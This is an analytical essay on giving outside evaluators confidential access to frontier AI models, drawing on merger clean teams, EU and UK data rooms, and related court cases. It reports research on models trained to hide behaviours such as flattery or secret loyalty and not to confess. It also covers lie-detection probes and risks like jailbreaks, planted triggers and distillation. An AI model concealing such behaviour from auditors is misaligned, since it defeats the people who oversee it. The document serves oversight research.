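# Confidential evaluation of frontier AI models: lessons from merger clean teams, competition data rooms and drug regulation

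## What outside evaluators need to see, and what developers need to protect

In a confidential evaluation of a frontier AI model, people outside the company that built the model examine material about it that the company keeps secret. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or close to the best performance of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The developer is the company that trains and controls the model. The evaluator is a person or body, independent of the developer, that tests the model or checks the developer's claims about it. Evaluators include METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do, and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

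Evaluators try to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards survive a determined attack. Most have had to do this by sending the model questions and reading its answers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to giving evaluators "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code never explains what "appropriate" means in practice. The code does suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

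Developers have reasons to limit access, and other companies have faced the same problem. Firms planning a merger use a clean team, a small named group that may see secret material but takes no part in commercial decisions that could use it. Competition authorities use a data room, a controlled physical or virtual space where named people examine secret material and from which they can take only checked output. Drug regulators hold thousands of companies' secret files. How well these arrangements suit AI depends first on what the secrets are.

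### Four kinds of secret

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters or monitoring. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite a 2024 estimate that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. A thief would get the trained model without paying for any of this. Evaluators want the weights so that they can retrain the model slightly (fine-tuning) to see what abilities its refusals hide, or calculate which change to an input would make it misbehave.

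Activations are the intermediate values a model computes while it processes an input. An evaluator can search them for things that don't appear in the model's answer, such as a pattern that tends to accompany lying. Activations are less valuable to a rival than the weights, but Bucknall and colleagues note that developers have reason to guard them if they could help someone reconstruct the model.

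Evaluators who can see the training data can check whether a model worked something out or copied it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing is less impressive if GPT-4 was trained on a long web page of animals that people have drawn in TikZ, as it may have been. Developers guard their datasets because they are expensive to assemble and because some contain users' private data. A less respectable motive is that secrecy makes developers harder to sue for copyright infringement.

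Internal records include the model's architecture, the training methods, the results of in-house tests, the design of the safeguards, and the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. Evaluators need them to check whether a developer did what it said it did. Criminals would like the description of the safeguards, and rivals would like the training methods, because algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, according to one estimate cited by Bucknall and colleagues.

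Evaluators also have secrets to protect, including their test questions. A developer that runs the interface can see every question sent through it. If the developer records those questions, they may end up in the next model's training data, which would make the test worthless. An AI data room would therefore have to prevent the developer from seeing the evaluator's questions, as well as prevent the evaluator from removing confidential material.

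### Three levels of access

Black-box access means seeing only the model's outputs. An evaluator can, for example, ask a "helpful-only" version of the model, one not trained to refuse requests, for help with a cyberattack and score the result. But evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and a low score may only mean that the evaluator prompted the model badly.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as selected activations or the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. Evaluators can use those probabilities to estimate how often the model would give a dangerous answer, without asking the same question hundreds of times. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access. This level of access already carries a noticeable security risk, since researchers have used word probabilities to work out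 details of a commercial model's internal dimensions.

White-box access covers all of a model's internals, including its weights. Evaluators can then intervene in the computation, for instance by altering activations partway through to see whether a behaviour appears that no prompt had produced.

Some definitions of white-box access include the training data and development documents, while Charnock and colleagues treat information as a separate scale. On that scale, "minimal" disclosure of training data is a list of the topics left out and the dangerous ones left in, and "comprehensive" disclosure includes the full composition of the dataset, the filtering method and a controlled way to query the data. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) adds a category between grey-box and white-box access, called "de facto white-box", in which the evaluator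 can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. This is enough for much of what evaluators want to do with weights, and a data room could in principle supply it.

### How much the access matters

The current debate over access took shape in 2024. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that a rigorous audit requires more than querying a model and observing its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argued that such black-box access was the minimum for an informative audit and avoided some of the risks of deeper access. Neither position establishes how much an evaluator gains from each further level of access.

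In a 2025 experiment that seemed to favour deeper access, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams tried to discover an objective hidden in a language model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but a team that could only send text to the model and receive text back through an API did not. The result became a standard argument for white-box access, though it does not show how much the weights helped and how much the data did.

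Later work found that access to a model's internals does not always help investigators. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. It then had an AI investigator examine each model with different tools. With chat alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, was a black-box tool that used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered activations helped on some of the easier models but had little effect or did harm on others, and one of them cut the success rate to 22.3%.

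This is a reason not to assume that more access always improves an evaluation, but I would not read it as a case for black-box access only. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use good evidence that a tool supplied. None of the tools gave it the training data, which the winning team in the auditing game had.

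In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (November 2026) made the most systematic measurement so far of what an evaluator gains from deeper access compared with more queries or more computing power. For three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, the probe, to act as the evaluator. They varied how deep the probe's access to the model went, how many queries it had and how large it was, and ran every combination 64 times.

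| | Fairness estimate | Manipulation detection | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer pass off the model's response to another input as the real one? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models of 24 to 72 billion weights |
| Access | Prediction, raw score, then hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, then hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, then hidden layers |
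| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | From a single query up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access, nearly all of it from one layer |

Deeper access reduced the error of the fairness estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03, while extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which evaluators can already see.

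For manipulation, Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how reliably it ranked a manipulated response above an honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the model's predictions stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. An evaluator who suspects the developer of cheating therefore gains little from making more queries with the same level of access.

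Lie detection fell in between. Access to one hidden layer raised the probe's score by 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.92 with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, compared with 0.90 with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. But on kinds of lies absent from its training, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more access sometimes lowered the score.

The manipulation result, which matters most to the case for deep access, comes from tiny classifiers with five input features, so the exact figures will not carry over to a frontier model. A developer willing to fake answers might also fake the activations it hands over, although Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder. They tested access only up to activations, not to weights or training data, which developers guard most closely and where the evidence is still thin. The study does support negotiating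 access by task. An evaluator measuring bias could accept more queries in place of access to internals, but one checking the developer's honesty should not.

### What each kind of access puts at risk

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, is the fullest attempt to map what developers stand to lose by giving outside evaluators access. It draws on three workshops held by a taskforce in late 2025 and on the views of 39 experts from developers, evaluators, government and the security field. Google, itself a developer with an interest in the findings, supported the project.

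Hurel and colleagues distinguish seven risks:

- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers (distillation).
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a hidden trigger.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards and leaves the model unchanged.
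- Accidental exposure: secret material gets out by mistake.
- Credential compromise: an attacker steals an evaluator's login.
- Access persistence: an evaluator's access stays open after the work has ended, and someone exploits it.

They treat weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks. Their access-risk matrix rates each kind of access against each risk. "High" means the attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access makes it meaningfully easier, and "low" that the access contributes only indirectly. A dash marks a combination they did not rate.

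| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence | Weaponisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, reading | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Model internals, changing | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High | High |
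| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | – |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – | Low |
| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High | Medium |

The ability to change a model's internals ranks as the most dangerous kind of access, and reading them is much safer. This distinction is useful to anyone designing a data room, because many of the tests evaluators want involve only reading, and fine-tuning can be done on a copy that the developer then destroys. Even querying a model carries some risk. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used large numbers of automated queries to distil OpenAI's models.

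Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative. The ratings describe what an attacker could do with the access, not how likely an evaluator is to become an attacker. Most of their examples do not involve model evaluation. The closest is LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023 with little to stop them passing it on. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

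### Bulky secrets and short secrets

The theft and reconstruction columns of the matrix suggest that, for confidentiality, whether a person can remember a secret matters more than whether access is black-box or white-box. Model weights are far too large to remember. Llama 3.3, the open model from which Sheshadri and colleagues made their main test set, has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Reciting them at one per second would take more than 2,000 years. An evaluator who works with such a model for a month can take its weights away only on a device or over a network connection.

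That proviso is serious, since 140 gigabytes fits on a USB stick. But it makes protecting the weights a matter of equipment, such as sealed ports, restricted networks and limits on how much data may leave. If only a few pages of checked text leave the room, the weights have not left with them. Distillation is a slower way to copy a model's abilities, and it needs a great many outputs, which a developer can count and cap.

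A training method may be short enough to describe in a sentence. FlashAttention, a technique from 2022, speeds up a central step of language models by doing the calculation in small blocks that fit into a chip's fastest memory. Bucknall and colleagues cite a claimed speed-up of 7.6 times. Its inventors published it, but if a developer had kept it secret, someone could have given it away in a single remark. Searching people as they leave can't stop them from remembering an idea, so protecting short secrets has to rely on rules about who is admitted, what they promise, where they may work next and what penalties they face if they talk.

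A training dataset is far too large to memorise, but the sources a developer chose and the proportions in which it mixed them might be short enough to remember. This may be why Hurel and colleagues rate training data high for reconstruction and give it no rating for theft. Internal records are mostly secrets that are short enough to remember. A newly discovered way past a safeguard is also short enough to remember, and an evaluator may be the first to learn it.

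The short secrets also create a difficulty even when evaluators behave well. An evaluator who works for several developers in turn will carry an understanding of one company's methods to the next. Charnock and colleagues warn that this can happen inadvertently, without the evaluator copying a document or knowingly breaking a promise.

### The proposal to borrow clean teams

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) compares AI with other industries. They want independent auditors to have deep access to non-public information and to examine whole companies as well as single models. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels to show the public how much confidence an audit deserves. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain.

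| Level | Length | Access | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, with word scores and reasoning traces; a few internal records | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box; safety documents, staff interviews, parts of the training data | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
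| 3, high | Several years | White-box; training data; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, the auditor largely takes the company's word. Level 2 should catch negligence and selective reporting of flattering test results. Level 3 should catch most cases of deliberate concealment, and level 4 should catch even a well-resourced company that is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought level 2 still lacked, among other things, protocols for protecting intellectual property.

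For that they propose two routes. The "high-tech" one relies on cryptography and on secure enclaves, areas of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The "low-tech" one brings auditors inside the company's security perimeter. The auditors undergo background checks, use company laptops and work on the premises, and the most sensitive material is split among different people. For the second route they suggest borrowing the clean team and the clean room from mergers. A clean room is a form of data room, an isolated environment for analysing sensitive information.

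The clean room suits the bulky secrets well enough, but the clean team, which is meant for the short ones, is a less obvious fit. In a merger, someone who has seen a rival's prices could use them to set their own firm's prices, so the remedy is to keep that person away from pricing. An AI evaluator has no competing product to price. The risk is that they will carry information into their next engagement, perhaps with a direct competitor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that developers who share auditors may worry about this. With so few qualified evaluators, a rule that barred each of them from working for a second developer would soon leave nobody to do the work.

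## Clean teams in company mergers

A company that wants to buy a competitor first has to learn what the competitor charges, what it pays its suppliers and what it plans to launch, because these all affect the competitor's value. But the two companies keep competing until the deal closes, and it may never close. A clean team lets the buyer value the target without the buyer's sales managers learning the target's prices.

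### Why the buyer can't simply look

Competition law forbids rivals to exchange information that would help them coordinate, even after they have agreed to merge. The ban comes from the Sherman Act and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act in the United States, and from Article 101 of the EU's main treaty in Europe. *Avoiding Antitrust Pitfalls During Pre-Merger Negotiations and Due Diligence* (2018), staff guidance by Holly Vedova, Keitha Clopper and Clarke Edwards of the FTC, which polices mergers together with the Justice Department, explains that a company that knows its rival's future prices has less reason to undercut them, and still knows them if the merger collapses. The guidance cites a hair transplant company whose chief executive repeatedly swapped price floors, discounting practices and expansion plans with the head of its intended merger partner. The FTC did not challenge the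 merger, but it charged the company over the exchange.

Merger law also prohibits gun-jumping, which means taking control of the target too early. The US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act) requires the parties to a large deal to notify the FTC and the Justice Department, then wait while the agencies examine it. A buyer that takes over the target's operating decisions during the wait violates the act, even if no shares have changed hands. In a 2002 case, the government objected to a merger agreement that required the target to get the buyer's approval for any discount above 20%.

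The EU Merger Regulation requires companies to notify the European Commission of a deal before carrying it out, and separately bars them from carrying it out until the Commission has cleared it. A buyer breaches these duties if it becomes able to exercise "decisive influence" over the target too soon, even if it never does so. In both systems, an exchange of secrets can count as evidence that the buyer has begun to act like an owner.

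The companies and their lawyers, rather than an authority, run the clean team. They write the agreement, choose the members and check that everyone obeys it. The authority may find out how well this worked only when it reads the companies' documents in a merger investigation. FTC staff advise lawyers who discover a breach to report it before the investigators find it.

### How a clean team agreement works

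The clean team agreement first specifies who may join. Members are usually outside lawyers and consultants, and a few of the buyer's employees whose jobs give them no way to use what they learn. FTC staff would exclude anyone responsible for pricing, strategy or competitive planning. They want outside counsel to vet every member, including people who join later.

Lawyers then sort the target's files. Files of little use to a competitor, such as an office lease, can go to everyone working on the deal. Sensitive files go to the clean team, and the most sensitive may go only to outside advisers. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2022) lists strategic plans, doctors' pay policies and planned expansions among the details a clean team might black out before the buyer's other staff see a document. Under EU guidelines, prices and quantities are the most strategic information, followed by costs and demand,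 and how old and how aggregated the data are also matters.

When many bidders are looking at a company, FTC staff suggest showing them less and saving the detail for the few who remain at the end. They also warn that a bidder may be able to work out a customer's blacked-out name by combining several documents. People with access to the data room should not be able to download or email files, and clean team members should not save them on drives that colleagues can open.

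The team must report its conclusions to the executives who will decide on the purchase. Its reports should contain only "blinded, aggregated" versions of the sensitive information, and a lawyer should read each one before it goes out. An executive might learn, for example, that a tenth of the target's revenue comes from contracts that expire within a year, but not which customers hold them. These reports are for the buyer's management, so clean team agreements don't show how to decide what an evaluator may publish.

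If the deal fails, the buyer is left employing people who know a competitor's plans. Hughes Hubbard's *Avoiding Antitrust Pitfalls During Pre-Merger Negotiations and Due Diligence*, a law firm's commentary on the FTC guidance, advises keeping them out of any decision-making role that the information could taint. The companies can agree to reassign them to products that don't compete with the target's, or to bar them from taking jobs in pricing, sales or strategy during a cooling-off period. The FTC staff suggest no length for this period, so the companies have to negotiate one. It makes sense to base it on how quickly the information goes out of date, since a five-year plan stays useful to a rival much longer than next month's discounts.

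Members must also return or destroy what they received. The FTC staff recommend clear instructions, consequences for ignoring them and a check that people have complied. They say that making bidders destroy both the data and their own analyses of it reduces the risk of later misuse.

### Altice and its ten executives

The telecoms group Altice agreed to buy PT Portugal in December 2014, when it already owned two of PT Portugal's competitors, Cabovisão and Oni. According to the European Commission's 2018 decision on the case, top managers from Altice and PT Portugal held three rounds of meetings in February and March 2015. PT Portugal's managers shared recent revenues and margins and the steps they took each month to keep business customers from leaving. Altice also asked for weekly performance figures, and when the first set arrived, it asked for more detail and got it. It also approved a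 PT Portugal advertising campaign and set targets for the company's negotiations with a television channel.

People at both companies saw the risk. PT Portugal's finance chief warned against holding large meetings while the deal awaited approval, and a senior Altice manager told a colleague that the emails seemed premature.

Altice had no clean team agreement. It argued that its ten executives were its clean team in practice, and that the managers of Cabovisão and Oni had seen none of the information. It also argued that aggregated figures are of limited use to a buyer trying to understand how a business works. The European Commission replied that nobody had signed a confidentiality agreement covering these exchanges, and that the executives ran the business themselves. The Commission did not have to prove that Altice had used the information. In its view, the harm was done once a competitor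 had received the information, and was difficult or impossible to reverse.

The Commission imposed two fines of €62.25 million, one for each duty Altice had breached. In September 2021 the EU's General Court cut the total by €6.22 million because Altice had told the Commission about the deal before signing and immediately afterwards, as Slaughter and May's *Altice loses appeal against European Commission gun-jumping fine* explains. In November 2023 the Court of Justice upheld the finding against Altice but reduced one of the fines to €52.9 million because the Commission had not properly explained the amount, according to LexBlog's *European Court of Justice Confirms Altice's Gun-Jumping Violation* (2023). That left Altice owing about €115.2 million. The legal maximum for gun-jumping is 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

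### Two American cases

In Omnicare v. UnitedHealth, the courts found a pre-merger exchange of information lawful. According to Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeals Releases Omnicare Decision Upholding Pre-Transaction Information Exchange* (2011), the health insurers UnitedHealth and PacifiCare began discussing a merger in early 2005 and signed an agreement that July. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had a favourable contract with UnitedHealth, but PacifiCare had refused it a similar one. Omnicare later sued, alleging that the insurers had conspired during their merger talks.

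In January 2011 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled for the insurers. It was the first federal appeals court to address information exchange before a merger, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Federal Appeals Court Clarifies the Bounds of Lawful Information Exchanges*. The judges accepted that exchanging prices can help to prove a price-fixing agreement, but here they found only "generalized and averaged high-level pricing data, policed by outside counsel", as quoted by Robins Kaplan, a law firm that had defended UnitedHealth. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, notes that the insurers could also point to a legitimate business purpose for sharing the data.

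The insurers thus won largely because of aggregated figures and a lawyer's supervision, two safeguards that the FTC staff later recommended. Winning still took them 62 depositions and a dozen expert reports.

The record US penalty for gun-jumping came in January 2025. The sister companies XCL and Verdun had agreed in July 2021 to buy another oil producer, EP Energy, for about $1.4 billion. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that XCL immediately stopped EP's new drilling, and that the buyers dealt directly with EP's customers and made EP give sensitive information to their businesspeople. Verdun noticed that some of EP's contracts were priced below the market and told EP to raise its prices in the next round of contracts, which EP did. The conduct lasted 94 days, until the companies amended their agreement.

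They settled for $5,684,377, with EP to pay half and the buyers the other half. The previous gun-jumping settlement, with Legends Hospitality a few months earlier, was for $3.5 million, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses Record Gun Jumping Penalty Secured by FTC* (2025). In July 2026, two medical device companies agreed to pay a larger HSR Act penalty of $12 million, but that was for failing to notify a deal at all. Cooley's *FTC Secures Record $12 Million Penalty for HSR Violation* (2026) gives the current maximum as $53,088 a day for each defendant. At that rate, 94 days would cost three companies about $15 million.

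The oil companies' penalty was only about 0.4% of the price of the deal. A second investigation could be a stronger deterrent than the penalty for a buyer that wants to close quickly.

The settlement terms in the Department of Justice's proposed *Final Judgment* (2025) amount to a short clean team agreement written by the government, to last ten years. In a future deal, the companies may seek a competitor's secrets only for due diligence or integration planning, under the supervision of antitrust lawyers. Nobody directly responsible for marketing, pricing or selling a competing product may see the information, and the recipients must delete it if the deal falls through. Directors, officers and staff with relevant responsibilities must certify each year that they understand a breach could lead to a conviction for criminal contempt of court.

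### Would a clean team work for AI evaluators?

Evaluators at a non-profit or a government institute don't train frontier models or advise a developer on strategy, so they would easily meet a clean team's entry rules. But developers hire people with the same skills, and one of them could recruit an evaluator who had studied a competitor's training methods the month before. For AI, the cooling-off period therefore matters more than the entry rules. If algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, a new training technique may lose much of its advantage within a year or two, and a cooling-off period of about that length would protect most of its value.

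Barring evaluators from working on a second developer's models within a year of working on the first's would considerably increase the number of evaluators needed. Suppose that five developers each want three evaluations a year, and that each evaluation takes six people a month. Two teams of six could do all fifteen without the restriction, but with it each developer would need its own team, for a total of thirty people. Those people would also depend on a single company's goodwill for years, and couldn't compare its practices with any other company's. A bar on working at two labs at once, which has been suggested for AI evaluators, would require fewer people but would let someone move straight from one lab to the other.

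Developers might also argue, as Altice did, that only people already doing the work can understand the material. Altice could have hired consultants, but many of the people qualified to advise on the details of frontier training may have come from a competitor or hope to work for one.

Altice's complaint about aggregated data is stronger in AI than it was in telecoms. An executive can use averages to decide what to pay for a company, but an evaluator who concludes that a developer failed to remove dangerous biology papers from its training data may have to identify those papers. The rule on destroying analyses would also cause problems, because an evaluator without its working papers could not defend its findings if the developer disputed them. It might be better to seal the working papers and leave them with a third party.

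A more basic difference is that an AI developer has no deal it wants to close. A company for sale opens its files because it wants a buyer, and a buyer who sees too little can lower its offer or walk away. FTC staff advise sellers to share the least information needed for effective due diligence. A developer that followed the same advice would decide for itself what an evaluator needed, and if the evaluator quit in protest, the developer might face no more than some bad publicity. Clean team rules can make a willing developer more comfortable giving access, but an unwilling developer would agree only if it wanted something it could not get without the evaluation, such as a licence or a large customer's contract.

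### What could replace the antitrust fine

Antitrust fines punish companies that share information too willingly. EP Energy paid half of the 2025 penalty even though it was the company being bought. A developer whose secrets leak through an evaluator, by contrast, is a victim, and the rival that receives them may become a stronger competitor. There is little reason to punish that under competition law, unless developers were using the evaluator to coordinate with each other.

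Fining the evaluator would be a weak substitute. A fine of a tenth of a small non-profit's turnover is trivial next to the value of a frontier training method. Losing all future access would hurt the organisation far more, but would not deter an employee leaving for a better-paid job at a developer. The threat of criminal contempt in the oil companies' settlement does apply to individuals, but it depends on a court order, which a private contract between a developer and an evaluator can't create.

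Targeting the developer that receives the secret is more promising. EU courts presume that a company that receives a competitor's information takes it into account, and the European Commission cited that presumption against Altice. If a developer hired an evaluator during the cooling-off period and put them to work on training models, a similar rule could require the developer to show that it had not used what the evaluator knew about its competitor. This would help with secrets that evaluators remember, because the competitor could hardly prove where an idea came from, while the new employer controls what its staff work on.

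Such a rule would work only if courts could act against the recipient. If an evaluator posted online a way to bypass a model's safeguards, anyone could use it and there would be no company to fine.

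## Data rooms and confidentiality rings in European and British competition cases

Companies planning a merger choose what to show each other, but a competition authority sometimes has to show a company its rivals' secrets over the rivals' objections. The European Commission can require every large company in a market to hand over its prices, sales and strategy papers, and may then use this material as evidence against one of those companies. The accused company has a right to answer the evidence before the Commission decides. But if its managers read the evidence themselves, they would learn what their rivals charge, and the investigation would cause the kind of exchange that competition law forbids.

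The Commission and its British counterpart deal with this by showing the evidence to the company's outside advisers, who promise not to pass it on to their client. (American courts do much the same with protective orders.) The advisers either work in a data room or join a confidentiality ring, a named group whose members receive the documents under signed undertakings.

### When the European Commission opens a data room

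The Commission sets out its accusations in a statement of objections. The company that receives one normally gets an electronic copy of the Commission's file, minus internal documents and other companies' secrets. Redaction works well enough for most documents, because whoever supplied a document can black out the sensitive parts and leave the rest readable. But a spreadsheet of prices is useless as evidence once the prices are blacked out.

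In June 2015 the European Commission published best practices for using data rooms in competition cases. Moldova's competition authority, the Consiliul Concurenței, has drafted rules on the same model, and its *Tabel de concordanță* (2026) sets the two texts side by side. The Commission may open a room on its own initiative or at the accused company's request. It considers how sensitive the information is, how far the case has progressed, what the room would cost to run and how likely a leak is. In merger cases, where the law sets short deadlines, it usually discloses only the secrets it relied on in the statement of objections. The accused company can therefore test the evidence against it, but has little chance to search its rivals' secrets for evidence in its favour.

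According to Van Bael & Bellis' *DG Competition Publishes Best Practices On Disclosure Of Information In Data Rooms* (2015), a law firm's summary, the Commission also seeks the rivals' consent, and the rivals' lawyers may enter the room to check the safeguards. If the accused company and the Commission's competition department can't agree on what to disclose, a Hearing Officer can decide, if necessary by ordering a data room. Hearing Officers are Commission officials who protect the procedural rights of companies under investigation and don't answer to the competition department.

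Only outside lawyers and economists may normally enter the data room on the accused company's behalf, and they must first sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can't take copies or notes away, or contact anyone outside while they are in the room. The only document about the data that they may give their client is a data room report, which Commission staff first check for confidential information. An adviser who breaks the rules can be expelled from the room, sued for damages and reported to their professional association.

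Most data rooms contain figures, such as sales, costs and bids, although the Commission has occasionally used one for strategy documents. The Commission may also include the software code behind its own analysis, so that the advisers can repeat the calculation and check whether a different method changes the result. It can hide who supplied the data by removing document numbers and country names, translating everything into one language, converting the currency or combining figures into totals. Combining figures limits the analysis more than converting the currency does, because an economist can't recover individual prices from a total, whereas converting every price at the same rate preserves the percentage differences between them.

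### A price regression in the data room

An invented example shows how an adviser can test secret data without taking it away. Four companies deliver parcels in a country, and two of them want to merge. The Commission collects the records of 40,000 deliveries and fits an equation to them:

price = *a* + *b* × (number of companies serving the route) + *c* × (weight of the parcel) + error

This is a regression, in which a computer finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that minimise the sum of the squared errors. The Commission is interested in *b*, the change in price associated with each extra company on the route. It estimates *b* at −€0.60 and concludes that going from four companies to three would raise prices by 60 cents, or 5% of an average price of €12.

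The merging companies' economist goes into the data room, runs the Commission's code on the same records and also gets −€0.60, so the Commission made no arithmetic error. But the economist notices that the routes with few competitors are mostly long ones, which cost more to serve however many companies compete on them. When the economist adds route length to the equation, the result changes.

| | Commission's equation | With route length added |
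|---|---|---|
| Price change for each extra company (*b*) | −€0.60 | −€0.10 |
| Standard error | €0.15 | €0.12 |
| p-value | Below 0.001 | 0.40 |
| Deliveries | 40,000 | 40,000 |

The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance. In the new equation it is larger than the estimate, and the p-value means that chance alone would produce an effect at least this big about 40% of the time. This removes most of the Commission's evidence for a price rise. The economist puts the table in the data room report, and an official checks it and approves its release. The merging companies learn that the Commission overlooked route length, without learning what any customer pays a rival.

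The European Commission's *Best practices for the submission of economic evidence and data collection* (2011) asks for results to be reported with estimated coefficients, p-values, standard errors and the sample size. The Commission gives little weight to a company's statistical analysis if the company doesn't supply the data and code needed to repeat it. When the Commission uses a statistical analysis itself, it may provide its own data and code on request, in a data room if necessary.

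The official who checks the report has to understand statistics, because a coefficient can reveal confidential data. If the economist added a variable that equalled one for a single delivery and zero for all the others, the equation would fit that delivery perfectly, and anyone who had the coefficients and knew the parcel's route and weight could work out its price. Two averages can also reveal a customer's price together when neither does alone. If 20 customers pay €10.00 on average, and 19 of them pay €9.80 on average, the other one pays 20 × €10.00 − 19 × €9.80 = €13.80. The official therefore also needs a record of everything already released from the data room.

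### The hospital data room that a tribunal found unfair

In 2013 the UK's Competition Commission, since replaced by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), was investigating private hospitals. It provisionally found that three groups, BMI, HCA and Spire, had market power over the prices they charged medical insurers. The Commission could order companies to sell assets, so the groups had good reason to check its analysis. But the published findings had many deletions. One paragraph consisted of the words "In relation to individual PMIs" (private medical insurers) and a symbol marking a deletion of unspecified length.

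The authority opened a data room for the groups' advisers. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *BMI Healthcare Limited v Competition Commission* (2013) includes its rules in full:

- Each group could send three advisers, who signed personal undertakings. Their firms signed separate ones.
- The room was open from 9am to 5pm on two days, with an official present throughout.
- Each group had two laptops containing the data, with no internet connection and no working USB ports, and one printed copy.
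- Advisers could bring nothing in except a two-page work plan, which staff inspected. Phones, notebooks and their own computers stayed outside.
- Staff locked up the advisers' handwritten notes overnight in sealed envelopes.
- Each group could take away one set of notes of up to 20 pages, after staff had read it and removed anything confidential.
- For three years, the advisers could not advise anyone on price negotiations between hospitals and insurers.

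Advisers also had to report any colleague they suspected of breaking the rules. The authority could exclude offenders, or the hospital group they worked for, from later disclosures, and unauthorised disclosure could be a crime.

The rule that caused the most trouble limited the notes to the client's own data, or figures derived from that and public information. The undertakings also prohibited any analysis that would help a hospital group understand its market position relative to the others, although the case was about that position. The advisers wrote down other companies' figures anyway, and BMI's advisers openly said so. Staff blacked out the figures and offered to treat them as a request for further disclosure. The groups took the matter to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which reviews decisions of this kind.

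The tribunal ruled on 2 October 2013, 15 days after BMI applied. It accepted that the information was sensitive enough to justify a data room, and that the authority was the best judge of this. But it held that this data room's limits on notes, facilities and time denied the hospital groups a fair chance to respond.

It called the restriction on notes "wrong in principle". Advisers could see their own client's data at the office and came to the room to see other companies' data. The authority was entitled to stop them from taking notes on that data out of the room, but that did not justify forbidding them to write any.

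Advisers couldn't take the data away, so they needed to be able to prepare their response in the data room, and the facilities were inadequate for that. They had nowhere to talk properly, since the rules required conversations to be "as brief and quiet as possible". They couldn't consult other material, test whether the figures were robust, or ask colleagues outside, even without revealing any data, how a point might fit into the rest of the response.

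Two days was also too short. The tribunal suggested that a data room should normally stay open during business hours until the deadline for responses, and allow repeated visits, because advisers draft a response in stages and discover what else they need to check as they write. The authority's later offer to release some of the material could not fix the problem, because the advisers had been unable to do the necessary work in the room.

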